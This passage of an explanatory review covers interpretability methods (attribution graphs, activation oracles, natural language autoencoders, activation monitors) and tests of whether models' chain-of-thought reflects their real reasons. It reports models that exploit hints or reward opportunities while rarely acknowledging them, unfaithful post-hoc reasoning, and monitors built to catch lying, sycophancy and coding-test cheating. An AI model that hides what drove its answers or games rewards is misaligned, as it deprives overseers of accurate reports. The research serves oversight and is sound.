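$$A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$$

The edges into a feature add up to its total input. For example, if a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives input from three nodes, its total input is the sum of those three edges.

| Source | Activation × weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|
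| "Texas" feature | 4 × 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3 × 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Error node | | 0.8 |

The total is 4.0. Half comes from "Texas", and a fifth comes from an error node that nobody can interpret.

The graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges, so software prunes it by ranking nodes according to their influence on the output along all paths and removing the weakest. This usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, strict pruning left 55 nodes with a completeness score of 0.70, and lenient pruning left 236 with a score of 0.87. The score measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from features rather than errors.

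**Grouping.** People then read examples of text that activate each remaining feature, label it, and combine features with similar roles into "supernodes". In the acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "digital" in different forms. Only the word's first letter, D, mattered there, so the researchers treated the three features as one.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model could have identified Texas as the state and then retrieved its capital, or learned to associate Dallas with Austin directly.

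The graph contains both routes. On the longer one, the "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. The "Texas" and capital features then jointly activate features that promote "Austin". A shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" operates alongside this route.

To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues pushed groups of features in the original model to negative values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

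The swap is the most convincing of these tests because it should produce a specific new answer. A general disruption might stop the model from outputting "Austin", but would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state the researchers had inserted.

The intervention method partly guarantees that the other tests agree with the graph. It holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so effects before that layer must match the graph. The researchers therefore rely mostly on changes in the final output.

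### What the graphs leave out

The Dallas example is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They also warn that their published examples are a biased sample, because they chose cases where the method worked.

Error nodes are one reason a graph may show that something important happened at a given layer and position without showing what it was. They have no incoming edges, so a path traced backward stops when it reaches one.

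The graph also treats attention weights as fixed, so it shows what information attention moved between words but not why. In the acronym prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends. This would be a serious problem for studying citations, because matching "Uganda" in the question to "Uganda" in the document probably depends on the model attending to the earlier word, and the graph does not explain why it does.

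The replacement model can also respond differently from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grew over later layers, so long paths through a graph are less reliable than single steps.

Even the most influential nodes may not be enough to produce the output. *WASD* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) held the top 3, 5 or 10 nodes of a graph at fixed values and made small changes to the prompt. The model, Gemma-2-2B, kept its original output only 31–50% of the time. The paper's own method, which searches for sufficient conditions, raised this to about 92% and needed fewer than two neurons on average for sentiment questions. But it set those neurons to 6.5 times their highest recorded activation, which might force a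 word that they had little to do with originally. The method is therefore better evidence about how to control an output than about what caused it.

Graphs are also hard to scale to long outputs because each one explains a single token. Building them for every step of a long written argument takes so much computation that *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) traces only selected tokens when comparing a model's computation with its written reasoning. Outside researchers can use tools released by Anthropic to build graphs for small open models such as Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, but not for commercial models whose weights are private.

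### Can software do the grouping?

Labelling and grouping one graph by hand can take one to two hours. In 2026, several groups tried to automate this step.

The simplest way to label and group the features in an attribution graph is to have another language model do it. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five example texts and the words the feature promotes. The same model then used the descriptions to sort the features into groups called supernodes. It started with the 50 most influential features, added the rest in batches, and then merged or removed some groups. This cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with 585 features.

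They tested the software on 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. In 97, it produced a supernode for the intermediate step, such as Texas. It missed the relevant features in two others, and in the last question the pruned graph contained none. Suppressing the supernodes lowered the probability of the right answer and amplifying them raised it, so the supernodes affected the output.

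The 97% is a success rate for grouping on a task where the researchers knew what to look for. The estimate that only a quarter of prompts yield insight covers the whole method on a much wider range of prompts, so the two figures are compatible. On arithmetic, Patel and colleagues found the automatic labels too coarse to capture the structure that earlier work had identified. They also searched 1,000 graphs for Wikipedia sentences without a known answer to look for. A language model picked ten for people to review, and two were interesting. In one, features related to rivers were active before Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the prompt hadn't mentioned water.

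In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) use fixed rules to group features by how each one responds to a few related prompts. In a test similar to the California swap, they suppressed the features for one state, amplified those for Texas, and checked whether the answer became "Austin". They let attention change during the test, which makes success harder to attribute to the method's own assumptions.

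| Features used | Successful swaps, out of 49 states |
|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 |
| Human groups for Texas | 38 |
| Most influential features, ungrouped | 6 |
| Random features | 0 |

The automatic groups did about as well as the human ones, but people had annotated only the Dallas graph. A swap also counted as a success if any of several combinations of groups produced it. In tests on other subjects, the automatic method succeeded on 78% of swaps between books, 42% between products and 19% between paintings. Random features never succeeded on more than 8% of swaps.

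ADAG works with the original model's neurons instead of a replacement model's features. It groups neurons that respond to the same input words and make the same outputs more likely, then has language models describe each group. On the Dallas question, it labelled one group of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct "Dallas Texas". Setting those neurons to zero reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

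Arora and colleagues also tested how well another model could predict a group's behaviour from the automatic descriptions and from an expert's. For the input words that activate a group, the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.77 with the automatic descriptions and 0.78 with the expert's. For effects on the output, it was 0.81 with the automatic descriptions and 0.65 with the expert's. The comparison is biased towards the automatic descriptions, because the researchers generated 20 for each group and kept the one that scored best on this same test.

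A group's description can still be misleading about what the group does. Arora and colleagues examined a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to give dangerous advice about taking pills. Without any intervention, 28% of replies were harmful. They then switched off two groups, labelled "pills safety redirect" and "medication safety deflection". Judging by the labels, switching off either group should make harmful replies more common. Switching off the first did raise the rate to 88%, but switching off the second lowered it to zero.

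## Can internal activity be put into words reliably?

Labels like "medication safety deflection" describe groups of neurons. Other methods feed the target model's activations to a language model, which describes them in sentences or answers questions about them.

### Three ways to train a translator

**Activation oracles** answer questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of four models to answer questions about the originals' activations. The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, a placeholder for each activation and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, software adds the target model's activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$, scaled to the same length:

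$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The training set had about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about hidden instructions to the target model, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, or requests for up to 20 tokens before or after the place the activations came from. The researchers scored the oracles by comparing their answers with the known ones.

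In a harder test, Karvonen and colleagues used versions of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the model's internals. Because the oracles get no training in expressing doubt, they often answer when they should not. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model* (2026) cites a test of released oracles in which about half the free-text answers were too generic to check.

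**Natural language autoencoders** write a description without being asked anything specific. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one model receives a single activation $h$ and writes a few short paragraphs, $z$. A second model sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared error between the original and the rebuilt version, $\hat{h}(z)$. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

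$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

A score of 0 means the autoencoder does no better than always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Autoencoders for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The score measures how much the whole description reveals about the activation, so individual sentences can still be false. For a text about Korean history, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were right more often when they were about broad themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to check single claims. All these checks test claims about the input text, so they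 provide little evidence about whether a description of the model's reasoning is right.

More training doesn't reliably improve the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that performance on every test improved early in training, but longer training could make some results worse.

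**Predictive concept decoders** pass the activations through a short list of concepts first. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built one for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An encoder measures how strongly each activation $a$ expresses 32,768 learned concepts and keeps the top 16 at each token:

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b)$$

A decoder receives only the result, $a'$, and a question. The encoder never sees the question, so it can't tailor the list to it.

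The pair first learned to predict web text. Llama read 32 tokens of a passage, and the decoder predicted the next 16 from the concepts at the last 16 tokens Llama had read. The decoder then trained on questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as their employment. Huang and colleagues tested it on multiple-choice questions about gender and age, which they had left out of that training. They separately scored each concept's description by how well another model could use it to predict where the concept would be active.

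A reader can trace a decoder's answer back to a few concepts, but the descriptions of those concepts may not explain much. In one example, the system prompt implied that the user was male, and the relevant concepts included the token "Jeff" and the name "Luis".

### Words the model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, get words from activations without a second language model. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts by computing how a tiny change to an activation at layer $\ell$ would change the model's final activations at the same position and all later ones. Averaging these effects over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix $J_\ell$. The lens then scores every token in the vocabulary:

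$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into logits. The highest scores go to the words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call such representations "verbalizable".

When researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", the lens showed the words "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. Suppressing the verbalizable part of the activations left the model's writing fluent but made complex reasoning harder, so these representations affect what the model does.

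However, most of the model's features lie outside this part, and the lens doesn't show them. The lens is also noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and its basic version covers only single-token concepts. Its output is a list of words, so a person still has to decide how they fit together.

### Could the translator be guessing?

Suppose the target model reads "The capital of Uganda is". A translator model can recover "capital" and "Uganda" from the target's activations, supply "Kampala" from its own weights, and write "The model is recalling Kampala". It could write the same sentence even if the target model had never learned the capital. The description would still look good because it fits the prompt, and when both models know the fact, it also matches the target's answer.

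Natural language autoencoders may be especially prone to this. Before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and imagine what a language model would be processing at the end of each one. The translator then learned to produce those summaries from activations, so it starts out imitating plausible guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their biggest worry about faithfulness is that the translator could infer things the activation doesn't contain. They also suggest that it has less room to do this than a model with the whole text, because it sees only one activation.

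The simplest control is to replace the activations with plain text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested translators on six sets of facts, such as countries' currencies and athletes' sports. A translator trained to read Llama 3.1 8B's activations got 64% right on average, the same as the ordinary Llama model given the text instead. For Ministral 8B, the translator got 61% and the text-only version 68%. A high score on these questions therefore doesn't show that a translator has learned anything about the target model beyond its input.

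Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from Llama's activations, then had an ordinary Llama answer from the reconstruction. It again got about 64% right. The activations contain enough of the prompt for a translator to answer this way.

Another control uses a translator built from a different model. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it got 0% to 20% right, depending on the set of facts, while Llama got 41% to 84% right reading its own. This gap doesn't prove that Llama's translator was reading Llama's knowledge. Ministral got no currencies right from the activations but 85% right from the text, so it probably failed to read even the name of the country.

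A better test gives the translator and the target model different knowledge. When Li and colleagues did this, they found that a translator that knew things the target model didn't would make up answers from its own knowledge.

Researchers can also supply activations from another prompt and ask the same question. If the answer stays the same, the question alone may have produced it. A stricter version keeps the topic but removes the original task. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that took activations from a description of only the nouns and entities in a question. Those activations still predicted with substantial accuracy whether the model would answer the original question correctly.

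Some evidence suggests that translators can do more than guess. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave the models prompts containing only a name, such as "My name is Maria Silva". They asked their translators, called oracles, about details such as the person's favourite food. The oracles had never seen the biographies because they were trained on the original models. They got 35% right for Claude 3.5 Haiku and about 14% for the open models, compared with about 5% for an untrained translator on the open models. Better guesses at popular foods and sports might explain some of the improvement. The models got over 80% right when asked directly, so the oracles missed most of what the models had learned.

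### Does the original run matter?

Oldfield and colleagues tested whether a monitor needs the activations from the run that produced an answer, or works as well with other activations from the same model. Their monitors output yes or no instead of a description, which makes them easier to score.

The main experiment used online posts whose writers ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model judged each post with and without a hint from the user about which answer to give. The researchers kept the cases where the model gave the hinted answer after seeing the hint, and a monitor predicted whether the answer would have been different without the hint. They trained and tested separate monitors on the original activations and on three substitutes, repeating each experiment five times. The table gives average AUROC.

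| What the monitor used | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same text, packed into one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same conversation, with an added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased post | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Gap between the answers' log-probabilities | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

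The original activations always performed best, but they beat the strongest substitute by at most 0.014. Paraphrasing reduced performance more, probably because the exact wording matters. A monitor could recover most of the loss by reading the original words in a different format.

The advantage was often larger when paraphrasing changed whether the hint affected the answer. Every method did worse in these cases, and the AUROC of the log-probability gap fell by as much as 0.275. An average over all cases can therefore understate the value of the original run.

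Activations may still be useful despite the small differences, because the substitutes also came from the target model, which had read almost the same text and may have repeated much of the same computation. The experiment shows that monitors rarely need the exact original run, but not that another model could do as well from the text.

### An observer inside the same model

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares models more directly. The researchers added a new role, the observer, to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer shares the assistant's weights and activations, but its only task is to answer questions about the assistant accurately.

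For some training questions, the observer received a user's prompt and had to predict something about the assistant's response. The researchers sampled five real responses to each prompt, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote questions and answers based on them. For other questions, the observer received a response and had to identify a hidden instruction behind it, such as a persona or tone. The researchers also trained two larger models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, on the same data about Qwen.

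They then tested all the methods on new kinds of behaviour, including changing a moral judgement to please the user, lying, and cheating on coding tasks.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer in Qwen | 0.907 |
| Same training without a separate observer | 0.877 |
| Assistant trained to be honest | 0.864 |
| More capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
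| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the same data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the same data | 0.647 |

The paper takes the large gap (over 0.2) between the observer and the two trained outside models as evidence that access to the assistant's internals helps. But both of those models did much worse than an outside model without such training. They may have been poor monitors to begin with, or the training may have suited them badly, so the gap probably overstates the benefit of sharing weights. The observer's gap of 0.079 to the more capable outside model may be a better guide, although that model lacked the observer's training.

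When the methods reasoned before giving a probability, the observer scored 0.823 and an outside model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.822. The coding test had only 40 examples. The researchers didn't assess free-form answers, so these results don't show how accurate the observer's descriptions would be. They acknowledge that the observer may have learned to predict the assistant's behaviour without being able to report its internal states.

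These results are compatible with those of Oldfield and colleagues. A monitor may benefit from using the same model as the assistant, even if having that model reread the transcript works almost as well as the original run.

### When several accounts fit

Two descriptions of an activation can both be mathematically exact. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the lens has more word vectors than the activation has dimensions, so many combinations of them produce the same activation. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the lens vectors were (1, 0) for "capital", (0, 1) for "Uganda" and (1, 1) for "Kampala". The activation (1, 1) is then both "Kampala" and "capital" plus "Uganda". It could mean that the model has found the answer, or that it has the country and the relation but hasn't combined them yet. Choosing the description with fewer words gives "Kampala", but that doesn't prove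 that later layers use it.

An intervention like the earlier swap of Texas for California could help show whether later layers use the country to find the capital or just output an answer already computed. If researchers subtract the "Uganda" vector, add one for "Peru", and the model answers "Lima", later layers are probably still using the country, since the swap should not turn an already computed answer into "Lima".

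Reconstruction scores can be ambiguous in a similar way. Chen shows that two descriptions can earn identical rewards even when they correspond to different sets of possible activations, because the average activation is the same in both sets. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards descriptions for capturing the whole set, and it limited the growth of unsupported details in tests on three model families.

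The same problem arises with explanations of behaviour. When Llama refuses a harmful request, it typically cites the user's safety, while Huang and colleagues' decoder cites legal liability. Concepts related to liability were active, but this shows only that the information was present. Safety, liability or both could have led to the refusal.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some of their accounts by editing the autoencoder's descriptions. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet about a man who grabbed a carrot, and the description suggested that the model planned to end with "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then often ended with "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time. This result is consistent with the model planning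 its ending, but the change might simply have made words from the edited description more likely.

Another experiment avoided that problem. Researchers asked Opus for a random odd number but told it in the system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and made the corresponding change to the activation. This made odd answers more common than a random change of the same kind did, even though the edit didn't name a number to output. The result supports the explanation that information about the reward affected the choice. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

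## Is the model's written rationale the reason for its answer?

Asking a model to explain its answer takes one sentence, while editing its activations to find out why it gave that answer takes special access and a lot of work. The model's rationale may describe what led to the answer, leave out an important influence, or give sensible reasons that had no effect on the answer.

### Before the answer, after it, or in summary

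Many models write a chain of thought before they answer. This reasoning becomes part of the model's input, so it can change the answer. An explanation that a user requests afterwards can't have changed the answer. It can still be accurate, but only if the model correctly reconstructs how it reached the answer.

Reasons written before an answer may not have affected it, because the model may favour one answer from the start. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this "post-hoc reasoning", meaning steps that justify a predetermined answer instead of reflecting how the model reached it. Similarly, a model can attach a citation to something it was going to write anyway.

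Users often can't see the model's full reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the raw reasoning, the summary that some providers release in its place, and the explanation in a product's interface. A summary can omit hedges, dead ends and corrections, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Someone who reads "I compared three sources and chose the most recent" can't tell whether the raw reasoning switched back and forth between two answers. Only a log of the system's searches can confirm that it opened three sources. Most published tests use the raw reasoning of open-weight models, so their results may not apply to summaries.

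### Three tests

To test a rationale, researchers change the prompt or the reasoning and see how the model responds.

The hint test adds an influence that the experimenters control. In *Lie to Me*, for example, Young (2026) tells the model that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option.
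3. The experimenters keep only the cases where the answer switched to the hinted option.
4. A keyword search or another language model judges whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The share of these cases in which the rationale acknowledges the professor's influence is usually called the faithfulness rate, but it covers only that influence. The rationale can still misdescribe everything else that contributed to the answer.

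Truncation and corruption test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. Suppose a library has three shelves of 12 books and lends out 7. The model writes "3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 7 = 29." In a truncation test, experimenters cut the reasoning before or after the first step and ask for the answer immediately. If the model still answers 29, it didn't need the missing text. In a corruption test, they change the first step to "3 × 12 = 46" and let the model continue. It might write "46 − 7 = 39", which shows that it followed the false step. It might also correct the mistake explicitly, or write "36 − 7 = 29" without mentioning it.

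In a counterfactual test, experimenters change a factor given as decisive in the rationale. Suppose a model recommends Hotel A, and its stated reason is that the hotel is closest to the station. The experimenters edit the prompt so that Hotel A is the farthest away, change nothing else, and ask again. If the model still recommends Hotel A, the distance wasn't decisive. They can also change something missing from the rationale, such as the order of the list. If the model recommends Hotel B whenever it is listed first, the order influenced the answer and should have been in the rationale.

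Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat an accurate self-description as a form of consistency between what a model writes about its behaviour and what it does on related inputs. Their general formula for consistency can be applied to the hotel case:

$$\phi = \mathbb{1}[R \rightarrow S] - 1$$

Here $R$ holds if two prompts differ only in the supposedly decisive factor, and $S$ holds if their answers differ. When $R$ holds, the pair scores 0 if $S$ also holds and −1 if it doesn't. If 30 of 100 recommendations stay the same after such a change, the average score is −0.30.

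An unchanged answer doesn't always mean that the stated factor had no influence. Hotel A may also be the cheapest, and its price alone may keep it in first place. The two passages that name Kampala cause the same problem.

### Results from 2023 to 2025

Young traces the hint test to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to prompts for difficult reasoning tasks. In some prompts, the correct answers to the worked examples followed a positional pattern, and in others an authority figure endorsed an answer. These features changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

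In the same year, Lanham and colleagues truncated the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. The answers depended on the written reasoning much more in some tasks than in others, a difference that a single faithfulness score for a model would have hidden.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave six kinds of hints to two models trained to write long reasoning. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that acknowledged it, so length was not a sign of honesty. The team also trained models with reinforcement learning in settings where they could earn rewards by exploiting hints. The models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

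### Twelve open models and six hints

Young extended the hint test to 12 open-weight reasoning models in early 2026. The 498 questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. Five of the six hints were the professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation, a tag containing an answer key, a statement about what the automatic grader expected, and an answer supposedly obtained by unauthorised access. For the sixth, the software moved the target option to the top of the list.

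The five text hints led models to switch their answer to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

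DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's. This doesn't show that the model became more faithful in a year, because Young's hints were more explicit, the hosted version of the model may have changed, and the judge may have accepted looser acknowledgements. An explicit instruction to use a leaked answer is easier to mention than a subtle cue, so the higher rate may be due more to the hints than to the model.

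Some of the switches may also be due to chance. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so we can't tell how often answers change for unrelated reasons. Answers switched in 186 of 5,976 runs when the target option was moved to the top. If many of those switches happened by chance, a similar number could account for a noticeable share of the 650 that followed the claim about an earlier conversation. The judge would count these chance switches as unfaithful because the reasoning didn't rely on the hint, so the 35.5% rate for that hint may be somewhat too low. Chance matters much less for the leaked answer, which was followed by 3,232 switches.

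### In the reasoning but not in the answer

Users who see only the final answer learn less about the hint. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words related to each hint. The search covered 10,506 responses in which the model had chosen the hinted option, taken from almost the same data.

| Where the hint words appeared | Responses | Share |
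|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The hint words appeared only in the reasoning in 94.7% of responses from Step-3.5-Flash, compared with 19.6% from Qwen3.5-27B. For GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in the reasoning in 93.0% of cases but in none of the 819 answers. Hints about a professor were the most likely to appear in both the reasoning and the answer (58.8%).

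These figures don't show that the models were hiding anything. The prompt told them to select exactly one answer and didn't ask them to explain it, and a reply of just "B" can't mention a professor. Reasoning often runs to thousands of tokens, which gives a keyword many more chances to appear. Some of the keywords, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", can turn up for reasons unrelated to the hint.

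A model can also mention a hint without admitting that it affected the answer. The keyword search would count "The professor chose B, but I should work this out myself," even though the model is denying that the hint mattered. The search does show that someone monitoring only the final answers would miss most of the references to hints, but it can't show how many of the references in the reasoning accurately described the hint's influence.

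### How the judge changes the rate

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) tested the difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it by giving the same 10,276 cases to three judges. A keyword detector found acknowledgements of the hint in 74.4% of cases, a pipeline that passed the remaining cases to three language models found them in 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 found them in 69.7%. The table compares the pipeline and Sonnet for each hint.

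| Hint | Cases | Pipeline | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Answer-key tag | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Automatic grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Leaked answer | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The keyword detector's results are less reliable because its published rates for the five hints imply an overall rate of about 82%, not the reported 74.4%. For the pipeline and Sonnet, the rates for each hint are consistent with the overall rates.

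For the professor's opinion, the two judges agreed on 56.5% of cases, which is barely better than chance. Cohen's kappa measures this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two unrelated judges with the same overall rates would reach:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.565 - 0.537}{1 - 0.537} \approx 0.06$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In 883 of these cases, only the pipeline found an acknowledgement, and in two, only Sonnet did. The pipeline accepts any response that matches a keyword pattern, while Sonnet had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

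The choice of judge also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the pipeline, at 98.9%, and seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think rose from ninth to third.

Which judge is more useful depends on the purpose. A mention of the hint may be enough to alert a reviewer that the prompt contained a leaked answer, but explaining why the model chose B requires evidence that the hint affected the choice. Young didn't check either judge against human labels, so the disagreement doesn't show which one made more mistakes.

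### Harder questions, more influential reasoning

A hint can affect an answer even if the written reasoning has no effect on it, so Jia and Mu (2026) corrupted the reasoning itself in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took correct answers with at least three steps of reasoning, changed one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Some changes altered a number or an arithmetic operation, while others inserted a false claim, such as a confident statement that a wrong option was right.

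The three models answered questions from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer, which Jia and Mu call error propagation.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

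Gemma almost always recovered from a false step on easy school maths, but on harder questions it more often continued to a wrong answer. Changing numbers in the reasoning caused errors in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K and 64.5% on a multistep arithmetic task in BIG-Bench Hard. False claims in words caused errors in 6.5% and 18.6%, respectively. Earlier changes caused more errors, with error rates of 33.5% for changes a quarter of the way through the reasoning and 22.5% for changes three-quarters of the way through.

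Jia and Mu's statistical model attributes 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of change. But their difficulty scale consists of four groups of tasks that also differ in subject, format and length of reasoning, so the 98.8% includes any effects of those differences. Comparing questions within MMLU avoids most of this problem because they share a format. Error propagation there ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

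Human labels also reduce the gap between the datasets. In a random sample, two annotators found error propagation in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. Many of the others were correct answers that the software had marked wrong. The human rates for MMLU and GSM8K were 15% and 0%, so the trend remained.

Jia and Mu found it much harder to distinguish silent recovery from explicit correction. For the same continuations, the share of silent recoveries ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of the judge's instructions, while the count of wrong answers did not change. A paper that reported only how often the model ignored its reasoning could therefore have reached very different conclusions depending on which version it used.

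A model's recovery from a false step doesn't prove that its original reasoning was unfaithful. In the library example, "3 × 12 = 36" may describe exactly what the model computed, even if it can compute 36 again after someone changes the text. Jia and Mu acknowledge this, but they go too far in claiming that reasoning on easy tasks carries no signal for a monitor, because text can contain accurate information about an answer without causing it.

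Another method trains the model to forget the knowledge behind one reasoning step, without editing the written reasoning. If the answer changes, the model probably relied on that knowledge. Sun compared this method with tests that edit the written reasoning and found the two related but asymmetric. A model trained to do better on one kind of test won't necessarily improve as much on the other.

### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

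These rates describe groups of responses, but a user usually has one rationale to judge. Shen and colleagues asked two experts to label individual chains of thought from four models on questions about logic, facts, mathematics and biology.

| Answer | Reasoning labelled faithful | Reasoning labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong | 189 | 204 |

Experts judged the reasoning unfaithful for nearly a quarter of the correct answers and faithful for almost half of the wrong ones. Checking whether an answer is correct is therefore a poor way to check whether its reasoning is faithful.

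The experts couldn't observe the models' computations, so they looked for signs in the text, such as one-sided explanations and, most commonly, skipped steps. These are good reasons to distrust a rationale, but a fluent rationale with none of these signs could still have had no effect on the answer.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, September 2026) compares how important a step in a model's rationale looks with how much that step changes the model's chance of reaching its answer.

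1. They cut the reasoning just before a step and let the model finish it 50 times.
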